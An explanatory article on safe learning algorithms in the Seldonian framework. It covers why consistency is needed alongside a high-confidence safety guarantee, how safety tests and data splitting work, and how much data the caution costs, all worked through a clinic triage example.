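# Consistency as a requirement for safe learning algorithms: can a conservative method still find a good solution given enough data?

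## What does it mean for a safe learning algorithm to be consistent?

A machine learning algorithm takes in data and returns a solution, which may be a classifier, a formula for predicting grades or a policy for dosing insulin. Some algorithms come with a statistical guarantee that they will rarely return a harmful solution, and they maintain it by returning no solution when they have too little data. An algorithm is also consistent if, whenever an acceptable solution exists, the probability that it returns one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The two properties are in tension because an algorithm that never returns a solution satisfies the safety guarantee but fails to find an acceptable solution when one exists.

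Most work on the question uses terms from the framework of "Seldonian" algorithms, which Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed with colleagues.

### A clinic with four models

A clinic wants software for triage, which means sorting arriving patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. Its training data, D, consists of records of past patients, each showing whether the case turned out to be urgent. Statistically, D is a random sample, because in another month the clinic would have seen other patients from the same population. The usual assumption is that each record is an independent draw from one distribution, and that future patients will come from that distribution too. The assumption can fail. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) study decisions such as loans, whose effect on a person's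 savings may take years to appear, and they warn that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed in the meantime.

An algorithm a turns the data into a solution, which the literature writes as θ, and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns when it trains on D. In the clinic's case θ is a triage model. To separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones the clinic needs a constraint function g, which assigns each solution a number for how much undesirable behaviour it produces. By convention a solution is acceptable, or "safe", when g(θ) ≤ 0. The clinic will put up with a model that misses at most 10% of urgent cases, so

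g(θ) = (true miss rate of θ) − 0.10

The word "true" matters. It refers to the share of urgent cases that the model would miss across the whole population, and nobody at the clinic knows that number. The staff can only count a model's errors on the records they have. Suppose the algorithm can choose among four models, whose true miss rates the reader can see and the clinic cannot. (Model D has nothing to do with the data D.)

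| Model | True miss rate | g(θ) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −0.05 | Yes |
| B | 8% | −0.02 | Yes |
| C | 10% | 0 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| D | 12% | +0.02 | No |

A solution's margin, −g(θ), is how far inside the safe region it lies. Model A has a margin of five percentage points, Model B two, and Model C none. Model B is cheaper to run than Model A, so the clinic would prefer B if it could be confident in it.

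With few records, it is hard to be confident about whether a model is acceptable. If the records contain 50 urgent cases, Model D will miss five or fewer of them, and so look acceptable, in about 44% of samples. Model B will miss six or more, and so look unacceptable, in about 21% of samples. An algorithm that relied only on the observed miss rate would therefore often accept Model D, which is unacceptable, or reject Model B, which is acceptable.

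### What the guarantee covers

Besides g, the clinic chooses a failure tolerance δ, the largest probability with which it will let the algorithm return an unsafe model. Here δ is 5%. A Seldonian algorithm is one that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The only random quantity in this expression is the data, so the 95% applies to the algorithm's results across possible data sets. Newcomers often read it as the probability that the model in front of them is safe, but a given model is either safe or not. Model D misses 12% of urgent cases regardless of which records were sampled. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues that is the standard reference for the framework, explains the probability by imagining many complete data sets, with the algorithm run afresh on each. If a thousand clinics serving the same population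 each ran the same algorithm on their own sample of patients, at most about fifty should end up with an unsafe model.

The clinic has therefore set two percentages. The 10% applies to a model and limits the harm to patients once it is in use, while the 5% applies to the algorithm and limits how often an unlucky sample leads it to a bad model. In a similar medical example from Thomas and colleagues, a user might accept a tumour classifier if it labels a malignant tumour benign with a probability of at most 0.1%, and then separately choose how often the learning algorithm may return a classifier that breaks this limit.

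The framework accepts a 5% chance of failure because zero is generally unattainable. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), the first public draft of the framework, explains that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. On their project website, UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers add that demanding certainty would leave an algorithm "paralyzed with indecision". In the clinic example, even if a model caught every one of a thousand urgent cases on record, its true miss rate could still be above 10%, though this is extremely improbable.

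Many algorithms in this literature meet the guarantee only approximately, and Thomas and colleagues call these quasi-Seldonian. They typically rely on the assumption that an average over many records is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples but rarely exact. Researchers accept the approximation because statistical bounds that avoid it can require an impractical amount of data.

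When an algorithm lacks enough evidence that any model is safe, it returns No Solution Found (NSF). This output allows the guarantee to hold on small data sets. Formally, researchers add NSF to the set of possible solutions and define g(NSF) ≤ 0, so abstaining counts as safe. The return rate is the share of runs that return a solution other than NSF. The failure rate is the share of all runs, including abstentions, that return an unsafe solution.

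Whether abstaining is safe depends on what the user relies on when the algorithm returns NSF, which is often the system already in place. One application in the *Science* paper adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, and undesirable behaviour there means more low blood sugar than the current treatment produces. Keeping the current treatment therefore satisfies the constraint. The clinic's constraint is absolute, so keeping the current system does not guarantee that it is met. If the nurses' existing triage routine misses 15% of urgent cases, returning NSF still counts as safe, even though the routine will go on missing them at that rate. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable where a decision other than NSF is required.

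### Why the constraint falls on the algorithm

The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbid harm outright, but Seldon's problem would have called for probabilistic constraints, which is why Thomas and colleagues chose his name. The research grew out of "high-confidence policy improvement", a family of methods that replace a decision-making policy only when the data show, with high confidence, that the new one performs better. Those methods fit the Seldonian definition, but the only undesirable behaviour they guard against is a drop in performance. Thomas and colleagues extended them by letting the user define what counts as undesirable.

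Their argument for doing so concerns who has to prevent harm. In ordinary machine learning, the designer writes an algorithm that searches for the θ with the highest score on some objective, such as accuracy, and a user who worries about harm must account for it in the objective or in the list of permitted solutions. A doctor, for example, can recognise a missed emergency but can't know which settings of a neural network will cause one.

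A user can discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty for it from the score, but the penalty's weight is hard to choose, as Thomas and colleagues show with simulated job applicants. They fitted a straight line that predicts aptitude from the quality of a résumé. The line rated one group too low and the other too high, and the average errors differed by 0.67 on a scale from −3 to 3. A penalty could bring this gap under 0.1, but its weight had to be about 4.9, and finding that number took far more data than a user would normally have. A user can instead state a limit on the gap itself without any analysis.

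Two natural ways to write down the limit fail. The first requires the chosen solution to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Each solution is either safe or not, so this probability is always 0 or 1. The requirement therefore reduces to choosing a safe solution, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which solutions are safe.

The other attempt is to admit every solution that looks safe with 95% confidence, then take the best of those. This goes wrong when there are many solutions. Suppose the clinic had twenty unacceptable models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing on a random sample. At least one would pass in 64% of samples, and if it were also cheap, the algorithm would choose it. In general, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the probability of choosing an unsafe solution can be as high as δ times the number of solutions, up to 1.

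The Seldonian framework places the constraint on the whole procedure that leads from data to output. The designer looks for an algorithm a that scores as high as possible on a measure of usefulness f(a) while satisfying Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i that the user specifies. This probability covers the algorithm's search through many models, so the designer has to account for that search, usually by choosing a candidate with one part of the data and testing it with another. Finding the most useful such algorithm is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, however poorly it scores on f.

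The framework's originators acknowledge that it does not address harms that the user did not think to include in g. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot constrain a model that somebody else has already trained. The framework is still in use. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to training language models on human feedback.

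### The second requirement

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier et al., 2019) introduced the word "consistency" to this setting. Its algorithm learns from logged decisions, such as which loan applicants a bank approved and what happened afterwards. The algorithm must let users define the fairness constraint, return an unfair solution with at most the probability that the user allows, and, with enough data, return a fair solution if there is one.

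The last condition contains an "if" because the first lets users define any constraint, and some constraints may be impossible to satisfy. Several popular definitions of fairness, for example, contradict each other. An algorithm should not be faulted for failing to find a solution that does not exist. If Model D were the clinic's only option, NSF would be the right output whether the algorithm had ten records or ten million.

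To state the property formally, write Dₙ for a data set with n records. An algorithm a is consistent if, whenever some solution θ other than NSF has g(θ) ≤ 0,

Pr(a(Dₙ) ≠ NSF and g(a(Dₙ)) ≤ 0) → 1 as n → ∞

Weber and colleagues use the same definition in their work on lending. Under assumptions about the problem, both groups prove that their algorithms satisfy it.

"Consistent" also has other meanings. In statistics, a consistent estimator is one whose estimates converge to the true value of some quantity as the sample grows. In logic, a set of statements is consistent if it contains no contradiction. People also call a model consistent when it gives the same answer to the same question twice, which describes the finished model rather than the algorithm that produced it. The statistical meaning is the closest to the one used here, but the job applicant example shows that even these two can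 differ greatly. With unlimited data, the fitted line converges to the best straight-line prediction, as a statistician would want, but that solution is unacceptable because the gap of 0.67 between the groups remains.

Neither the guarantee nor consistency implies the other, because the guarantee applies at every sample size, while consistency concerns only the limit as the data grows. An algorithm that returns the cheapest model with an observed miss rate of 10% or less is consistent in the clinic's case, since with enough records Models A and B are almost certain to pass and Model D is almost certain to fail. Yet if Model D is the cheapest of the four, the algorithm returns it in about 44% of samples with 50 urgent cases, nearly nine times what the clinic allows.

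In the limit, however, consistency is stricter than the guarantee, which would permit an unsafe model in 5% of runs no matter how many records the clinic collected. Consistency requires both that share and the share of abstentions to fall to zero. The definition doesn't specify how much data this should take, so an algorithm can be consistent even if it returns NSF on every data set the clinic could realistically gather. A consistent algorithm also doesn't have to find the cheaper model. It can settle on Model A and never return Model B.

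## Why is a safety guarantee not enough on its own?

An algorithm that ignores its data and returns NSF every time is Seldonian. By definition g(NSF) ≤ 0, so its output is safe on every data set, and

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) = 1 ≥ 1 − δ

for any δ, including zero. Nothing in this argument depends on g, so it holds for every constraint that a user could write down and for any number of constraints at once. It holds even if there are no records. A vendor could sell the clinic this algorithm and truthfully certify that it will never return an unsafe triage model.

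Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) satisfies the safety guarantee, and they call it "trivially Seldonian". They deliberately included NSF among the possible outputs so that every problem would have at least one Seldonian algorithm, however little data there is, and the algorithm that always returns NSF is the one certain to exist.

A Seldonian algorithm can do worse than be too cautious. Another algorithm that also ignores the records returns Model D, which misses 12% of urgent cases, with probability 5%, and otherwise returns NSF. Its output is safe with probability 95%, as the clinic asked, even though every model it returns is unsafe. The framework allows the random draw because Thomas and colleagues count any random numbers an algorithm uses as part of its data.

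### How many of the returned models can be unsafe

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that end with an unsafe model. A clinic that has just received a model is more interested in a different share: among the clinics that receive one, how many receive an unsafe one? Since NSF counts as safe, an unsafe output is always a returned model, so the guarantee amounts to

Pr(returned and unsafe) ≤ δ

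Dividing by the return rate gives

Pr(unsafe | returned) = Pr(returned and unsafe) / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned)

If the algorithm always returns a model, at most 5% of the returned models are unsafe. If it returns a model in only 10% of runs, up to half of the returned models (5% / 10%) could be unsafe. Out of a thousand clinics, a hundred would receive a model, and up to fifty of those models could be unsafe. At a return rate of 5%, every returned model could be unsafe, which is why the random algorithm can return only Model D and still meet the guarantee.

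An algorithm that uses its data usually does better than this worst case, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose each clinic has 50 urgent cases set aside for testing. The algorithm uses other records to pick one model, and returns that model only if it misses at most one of the 50. This rule is strict enough for the guarantee, because a model whose true miss rate is just above 10% passes in only about 3.4% of samples. Suppose also that Model D is the cheapest, and that the algorithm picks it at 900 of 1,000 clinics and Model A at the other 100.

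| Model tested | Clinics | Chance of passing | Clinics that receive the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (unsafe) | 900 | 1.3% | about 12 |
| A (safe) | 100 | 28% | about 28 |

About 40 clinics receive a model, and 12 of those, or 30%, receive an unsafe one. Among all thousand clinics, the failure rate is 1.2%, well below the 5% they allowed. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms because few of the people tested are ill. Here, acceptable models are rare among those the algorithm tests.

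No algorithm can guarantee for every population that 95% of the models it *returns* are safe, unless it always abstains. In a population where every available model is unacceptable, any returned model is unsafe, so the algorithm would have to abstain on every data set that population could produce. But with some small probability, that population could produce the same records as one that has a good model. The algorithm has only the records to go on, so it would have to abstain in both cases. A designer can avoid this only by assuming something about how common acceptable models are, an assumption the Seldonian guarantee does not require.

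If an acceptable solution exists, consistency solves the problem in the limit of infinite data. The return rate then tends to 1, which lowers the bound to δ, and the actual share of unsafe models falls to zero along with the failure rate. Neither of the useless algorithms is consistent, because one never returns a model and the other returns only unsafe ones.

If no acceptable solution exists, consistency imposes no condition, and any model a Seldonian algorithm returns is unsafe. The clinic doesn't know in advance whether one exists, so it should be wary of a model from an algorithm that nearly always abstains, even if the vendor advertises 95% confidence.

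### Two ways to exclude useless algorithms

Thomas and colleagues rely on the designer's measure of usefulness, f, which they propose should give a low score to an algorithm that always abstains. This gives the designer a reason to look for a Seldonian algorithm that returns NSF less often. The approach has the advantage of working at any sample size. If the clinic has 50 urgent cases on record, f can rank two algorithms by how well they do with 50 cases.

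One difficulty is that f needs a value for NSF. In Thomas and colleagues' regression example, f is based on the squared error of the algorithm's predictions. NSF makes no predictions, so the designer has to decide how large an error to assign it. A low score on f also does not disqualify an algorithm, because f is a goal and not a requirement.

f does not necessarily penalise the algorithm that returns Model D at random, either. Suppose f measures how much money the clinic saves, and NSF saves nothing. Model D is cheap, so returning it occasionally scores higher than always returning NSF. The designer may have left safety out of f, reasonably expecting the constraint to enforce it.

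Metevier and colleagues instead make consistency a separate requirement, and a designer can prove that an algorithm meets it without assigning a value to NSF. However, the requirement concerns only the limit of infinite data, so it does not exclude algorithms that need an unrealistic amount of data. The two approaches work best together, because consistency excludes algorithms that never become useful and f ranks the others at the clinic's actual sample size.

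### The same problem in older work

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) distinguished two errors that a statistical test can make: rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. In the clinic's case, the hypothesis is "this model is unsafe", and returning the model means rejecting that hypothesis. The first error is then returning an unsafe model, and the second is abstaining when the model is safe.

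Neyman and Pearson observed that errors of the first kind, in which a test rejects a true hypothesis, are very easy to control. A test rejects the hypothesis when the data fall in a region w, so shrinking w can make the probability of this error as small as one likes. If w is empty, the test never rejects anything, which for the clinic means always returning NSF. Neyman and Pearson therefore fixed the probability of the first error, P₀(w) = ε, and among the regions that satisfy this, they looked for the one with the largest P₁(w), the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when a particular alternative is true.

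In one example, Neyman and Pearson compared two tests for whether measurements vary more than they should, using a sample of five. Each test raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the true spread is twice what it should be, one test misses this in 42% of samples and the other in 49%, so you can't tell from the false alarm rate alone which test is better.

Statisticians now call the largest probability of the first error a test's *size*, and the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis its *power*. The clinic's rule of at most one miss in 50 has a size of about 3.4%. Its power is 28% for Model A and 8% for Model B. With 500 urgent cases, the clinic could allow 38 misses and keep the size below 5%. The power would then rise to more than 99% for Model A and about 41% for Model B. Statisticians call a test consistent if its power tends to 1 as the sample grows. This is the closest counterpart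 in testing to consistency for a learning algorithm. Neyman and Pearson's criterion compares tests at a fixed sample size, so it is more like the objective f.

Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied abstention on single cases in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner studies labelled examples of a concept, such as who counts as a dependant for US income tax, and outputs a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" about each new person. They call the learner reliable if the program's "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. They note that this is easy to achieve, because the learner can skip the examples and output a program that always answers "I don't know".

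An added condition of usefulness requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. The user chooses ε and δ. The learner's running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, which also limits how many examples it can use. Consistency is weaker in this respect because it sets no such limit.

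δ has a different job here. In the Seldonian guarantee it is the probability of a harmful result, while for Rivest and Sloan it is the probability that the program turns out not to be useful enough, and wrong answers are forbidden outright. They can afford this because of how their method works. The learner keeps a list of every candidate formula that fits the examples, and the program answers only when all the formulas on the list agree. The correct formula is always on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. This requires error-free labels and a correct formula among the candidates. The clinic can count on neither, because two patients with identical records may differ in whether they need a doctor at once.

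In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) drop the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Their learner receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary, and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. They also require a limit, B(ε, δ), on how many times the learner answers "I don't know" during a run, so that it cannot abstain forever.

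For estimating the probability that a biased coin comes up heads, they give the limit

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

With ε at five percentage points and δ at 5%, the learner can abstain about 738 times before it must commit to an answer. It can meet this limit because it observes an outcome, here a coin toss, each time it answers "I don't know". A clinic that receives "No Solution Found" (NSF), by contrast, gets no new records with it.

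A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain far more often than a learner allowed to guess would make mistakes. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present together. With n features to choose from, a learner allowed to guess can find the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions. A limit on abstentions therefore makes a learner practical only if the limit is reasonably small, which is why Li and colleagues would like it to be polynomial.

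The philosopher William James made the underlying point about belief in 1896, when he argued that believing what is true and avoiding error are separate aims, since a person can avoid all error by believing nothing. He thought evidence alone could not settle how to weigh the two aims. He accepted suspending judgement on most scientific questions, where waiting does little harm, but argued that some choices leave no neutral option. For example, a man who waits to propose to a woman until he is certain she is perfect loses the marriage just as surely as if he had decided against it.

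### When abstaining is not safe

In triage, it may not be safe for an algorithm to abstain. Patients keep arriving whether or not it returns a model, and somebody has to decide who sees a doctor first. Even taking patients in order of arrival is a triage rule, and probably a bad one. Setting g(NSF) ≤ 0 treats returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) as safe, which is wrong if the clinic has no acceptable fallback.

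Write θ₀ for the fallback. A clinic ends up with unsafe triage if the algorithm returns an unsafe model, or if it returns NSF and θ₀ is itself unsafe. When θ₀ is unsafe, the probability of this is

Pr(returned and unsafe) + Pr(NSF)

In the earlier example, the nurses' routine missed 15% of urgent cases, so g(θ₀) = +0.05. Always returning NSF, which had looked perfectly safe, now leaves every clinic with unsafe triage. To reduce the probability of unsafe triage to 5%, an algorithm would have to return a safe model in at least 95% of runs. The rule of at most one miss in 50 falls far short of this, because even if the algorithm tested Model A every time, 72% of clinics would receive NSF and keep using the nurses' routine.

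Rejecting an unsafe model can also make things worse. Out of a thousand urgent cases, Model D would miss 120 and the nurses' routine would miss 150, so a clinic that correctly rejects Model D under its 10% limit ends up missing 30 more. An NSF result accurately indicates that the algorithm lacks the evidence to certify a model, but it doesn't mean the patients are safe.

The insulin application avoids the problem because Thomas and colleagues define g relative to the current treatment, θ₀:

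g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

Here H is the record of one day of treatment, E is the average over such days, and r′ is a score that is lower for worse days. If θ is θ₀, the two averages are equal and g is zero, so the fallback always satisfies the constraint.

The clinic could do the same by defining g as a model's miss rate minus that of the nurses' routine. Model D would then be acceptable, as would a model that missed 14% of urgent cases, so the clinic could no longer guarantee its 10% limit. It could instead keep the limit and set g(NSF) > 0 to reflect what happens to patients when the algorithm abstains. But then no algorithm could offer the guarantee for every population, because in some populations none of the available models is acceptable.

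## How does such a method decide whether to return a solution?

The clinic's rule of at most one miss in 50 was a small example of the standard procedure, in which an algorithm picks one model using some of the records and tests it on the rest. Thomas and colleagues build their algorithms this way, in four steps:

1. Divide the data D into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Candidate selection: use D₁ to choose a single solution, the candidate θc.
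3. Safety test: use D₂ to compute an upper bound U, a number that is at least g(θc) with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If U ≤ 0, return θc. Otherwise return NSF.

If the user sets several constraints, the safety test computes a bound for each, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if every bound is at or below zero.

The design goes back to the framework's forerunner, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015). *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) still splits the data to separate the choice of a policy from its safety test. Other designs are possible, and UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* cautions against treating this one as "the" Seldonian algorithm, since any procedure that meets the guarantee qualifies.

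### Computing the upper bound

To test a model, the clinic scores each urgent case in D₂ as 1 if the model misses it and 0 if not, then subtracts 0.10 from each score. The average of the results, ḡ, is the observed miss rate minus the 10% limit. ḡ estimates g(θc), but an unlucky sample can make the estimate too low, so U adds an allowance to it.

One way to set the allowance is Hoeffding's inequality:

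U = ḡ + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

Here m is the number of scores and b is their range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For the clinic, b is 1. The bound holds for any sample size and any distribution of independent scores within that range.

The other common choice comes from Student's t-test:

U = ḡ + (s / √m) · t(1−δ, m−1)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample, and t(1−δ, m−1) is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 when δ is 5% and the sample is large. The allowance is smaller when the scores vary less, because s is smaller. But the bound is exact only if the average score is normally distributed, so an algorithm that relies on it is quasi-Seldonian.

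Suppose D₂ contains 700 urgent cases and each model's miss rate on them equals its miss rate in the whole population. With δ at 5%, Hoeffding's allowance is √(ln 20 / 1400), or 4.6 percentage points, for either model. The t-test's allowance is 1.4 points for Model A and 1.7 for Model B. The table gives the bounds on the miss rate itself, so a model passes if its bound is at most 10%.

| Model | Misses in 700 | Observed miss rate | Hoeffding bound | t-bound |
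|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 5% | 9.6% (pass) | 6.4% (pass) |
| B | 56 | 8% | 12.6% (fail) | 9.7% (pass) |
| D | 84 | 12% | 16.6% (fail) | 14.0% (fail) |

Model B is acceptable. With 700 cases, the method returns it when using the t-bound but not when using Hoeffding's bound. Hoeffding's allowance is larger because the bound must hold for every possible distribution.

Because the t-bound is approximate, its error rate here can be slightly above the 5% the clinic chose. It passes any model with up to 57 misses, and a model whose true miss rate is just over 10% will stay within that limit in about 5.5% of samples. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the clinic can avoid the problem by calculating the binomial probabilities exactly. The exact bound for 56 misses in 700 is about 9.9%, so Model B passes with the full guarantee. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies,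 uses exact binomial tests. These tests don't work for quantities such as money or grades, which need a more general bound.

Constraints that compare groups require extra steps. In their university admissions example, Thomas and colleagues limit the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women. They pair each man with a woman, record the difference between their errors, and leave unpaired members of the larger group out of the test. Since the gap can go in either direction, they compute an upper bound for each direction, using δ/2 each time, and keep the larger bound.

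For more complicated constraints, UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes an interface proposed by Stephen Giguere, in which the user types a formula and the algorithm computes bounds for its parts. Suppose the clinic wants miss rates for men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. If the intervals computed from D₂ are 4% to 7% for men and 5% to 10% for women, the gap could be as large as six points (10% − 4%). U is then +0.01, so the algorithm returns NSF. Both intervals have to hold at once with probability 1 − δ, so δ has to be split between them.

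### Why the test needs its own data

The algorithm keeps D₂ out of the search because U is a valid bound only for a solution chosen without looking at the test data. If the algorithm computed U for every solution on the same records and returned the best one that passed, it would tend to pick solutions that passed by luck, as in the earlier example of twenty unsafe models. The probability of returning an unsafe solution would be at most δ times the number of solutions, but this limit is useless for a linear regression, which has infinitely many.

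Splitting the data removes the problem, and the proof is short. Suppose the algorithm returns an unsafe solution. That solution can't be NSF, which counts as safe, so it must be the candidate, and the candidate must have passed the test. Therefore g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0, which together mean that g(θc) > U. In other words, the algorithm can return an unsafe solution only if the upper bound has failed:

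Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ Pr(g(θc) > U)

Now hold D₁ fixed. The candidate is then one particular solution, and D₂ is a fresh sample that had no influence on the choice. By the definition of U, the bound fails with probability at most δ. This is true for every possible D₁, so it is also true on average over all of them, and

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ

UMass lists a 2022 paper with machine-checked proofs of several components of the safety argument for some Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms.

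The proof holds however the algorithm chose θc, whether candidate selection trains a neural network, uses a crude rule of thumb or picks Model D every time. A bad selection method makes the algorithm return NSF more often, but does not make it less safe. The software in *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, therefore lets developers plug in their own model, from linear regression to deep networks, and then applies the same kind of test.

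The proof requires D₁ and D₂ to be independent. The clinic would violate this if records from one patient's visits ended up in both parts. It would also violate independence if it tested a second candidate on the same D₂ after the first one failed, which is why UMass says that a new run after NSF needs entirely new test data.

### Choosing a candidate that will pass

Safety does not depend on the candidate, so the simplest approach would be to choose the solution that scores best on D₁, which for the clinic is the cheapest model. If that is Model D, it will almost certainly fail the test, and the clinic will get no model even though Model A would have passed.

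Thomas and colleagues therefore have the algorithm predict the result of the test before choosing. It looks for the solution with the best score on D₁ among those that satisfy

ḡ₁ + 2 (s₁ / √|D₂|) · t(1−δ, |D₂|−1) ≤ 0

This is the t-bound with two changes. First, the average ḡ₁ and standard deviation s₁ come from D₁, because the algorithm may not use the data in D₂ yet. It is allowed to use the size of D₂, and does because the actual test will too. Second, a factor of 2 doubles the allowance.

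Solutions that don't satisfy the condition stay in the search with a penalty. In the regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues score each of them worse than any solution predicted to pass, and the score gets worse as the predicted bound rises, which steers the search towards solutions closer to passing. If the algorithm predicts that every solution will fail, it still sends the most promising one to the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) does the same with policies.

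The doubling compensates for predictions from D₁ that tend to be too optimistic. The search looks for solutions that do well on D₁, and some do well there only by chance. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, the search is especially likely to find a policy that is predicted to pass easily but then fails when data are scarce.

The effect can be large in the clinic example. Suppose the clinic has 875 urgent cases, with 175 in D₁ and 700 in D₂, and Model D is one of twenty cheap models that each miss 12% of urgent cases, with errors independent of one another. Without the doubling, the algorithm predicts that a model will pass if it misses at most 14 of the 175 cases. Each of the twenty has about a 6% chance of meeting this limit, and at least one meets it in about 71% of samples. The algorithm then sends a cheap, unacceptable model to the test, where it almost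 always fails, and the clinic receives a needless NSF. With the doubling, the limit falls to 11 misses. Each model then has just under a 1% chance of meeting it, and at least one does in only about 17% of samples.

Too much pessimism can also rule out less expensive models. If Model B misses 14 of the 175 cases, its predicted bound is 9.7% without the doubling and 11.4% with it, so the doubling makes the algorithm choose the more expensive Model A instead. This may still be worthwhile, since Model B would pass the t-test on D₂ in only about 59% of samples, while Model A would almost always pass.

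The theory does not require a factor of exactly 2. UMass calls the doubling a "hack" and lists finding a more principled prediction as an open problem. In their 2017 draft, Thomas and colleagues multiplied the allowance by √2 when the test used Hoeffding's inequality. RobinHood, the algorithm for fair loan decisions that came with the first consistency proof in this setting, doubles the allowance and also requires candidates to pass the predicted test by a small constant, ξ, which the proof uses.

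### How to divide the data

The regression algorithm in the *Science* paper puts 20% of the data in D₁ and 80% in D₂, while RobinHood puts 40% in D₁ and 60% in D₂. The loan tutorial for UMass' software also reserves 60% for the test, as does the sample code in UMass' *Safety Test*, which calls the choice arbitrary.

A larger D₁ makes it easier to find a good candidate and predict whether it will pass, while a larger D₂ makes the bound tighter. If the clinic changes the split of its 875 urgent cases from 20/80 to 40/60, D₁ grows from 175 cases to 350, and the chance that one of the twenty bad models looks good enough falls from 71% to about 19%. But D₂ shrinks to 525 cases, which raises Model A's Hoeffding bound from 9.6% to 10.3%, so the algorithm can no longer return Model A.

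The best split therefore depends on how many unsafe solutions look attractive and how far inside the limit the good solutions lie, neither of which the clinic knows in advance. UMass suggests letting candidate selection take records from D₂ as long as they seem more useful for the search than for the test, but presents this as an open problem.

### Testing more than one candidate

If a method tests only one candidate, one bad choice leads to NSF. *CSPI-MT* (2024) studies policies that treat everyone above a cutoff. It reports that when the data are noisy and the effects small, a single cutoff chosen on one part of the data often fails on the other, so it tests several cutoffs instead.

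The algorithm then has to account for the number of tests. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of solutions, so that the chances of a lucky pass still add up to at most δ. The clinic could even skip the split and test all its models on all 875 cases. With 23 models (A, B, C and the twenty bad ones), each test would use δ/23, and Model A's Hoeffding bound would be 10.9%. The clinic would have to refuse Model A, although it could return it by testing it alone on 700 cases.

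The correction is less strict if the algorithm first uses D₁ to reduce the number of candidates, as *CSPI-MT* does. Holm's method, which *StepCOPS* applies to all of its candidates, also makes it less strict. It tests the candidate with the strongest evidence at δ/K, where K is the number of candidates, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, fixes the order of its tests beforehand and stops at the first failure. Every test can then use the whole of δ, because the algorithm can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

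*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses every record for both the search and the test instead of splitting the data. To keep the search from fitting the sample too closely, it limits how much the choice of policies can depend on any one record. A modest correction to the bounds accounts for the remaining dependence. In an application to personalised text messages at a large technology company, the method detected safe policies up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantees, and needed much less data. Cho and colleagues developed it for cases with many candidate policies and small effects, where splitting the data works worst.

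## Why are high-confidence methods conservative, and how much data does the caution cost?

Model B is acceptable, but it failed the safety test under Hoeffding's bound with 700 urgent cases. We can calculate how many more cases it would have needed to pass.

### How much data a safety test needs

For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a miss rate, Hoeffding's bound adds an allowance of √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ) to the observed average ḡ. Suppose the sample is neither lucky nor unlucky, so that ḡ equals the true g(θ), which is minus the margin. The candidate then passes if the allowance is no larger than the margin. Squaring both sides and solving for m gives

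m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²)

With exactly this many cases, a model passes if its observed miss rate is no higher than its true one, which happens in about half of samples. For better odds the margin also has to absorb some bad luck. To pass in 90% of samples, the clinic needs roughly

m ≈ ( √( ln(1/δ) / 2 ) + 1.28 s )² / margin²

where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, about 0.27 for Model B. With δ at 5%, the requirements are as follows.

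| True miss rate | Margin | Cases for even odds | Cases for 90% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Model A) | 0.05 | 600 | about 900 |
| 8% (Model B) | 0.02 | 3,745 | about 6,200 |
| 9% | 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 25,000 |

Model C, which has no margin, has no finite requirement.

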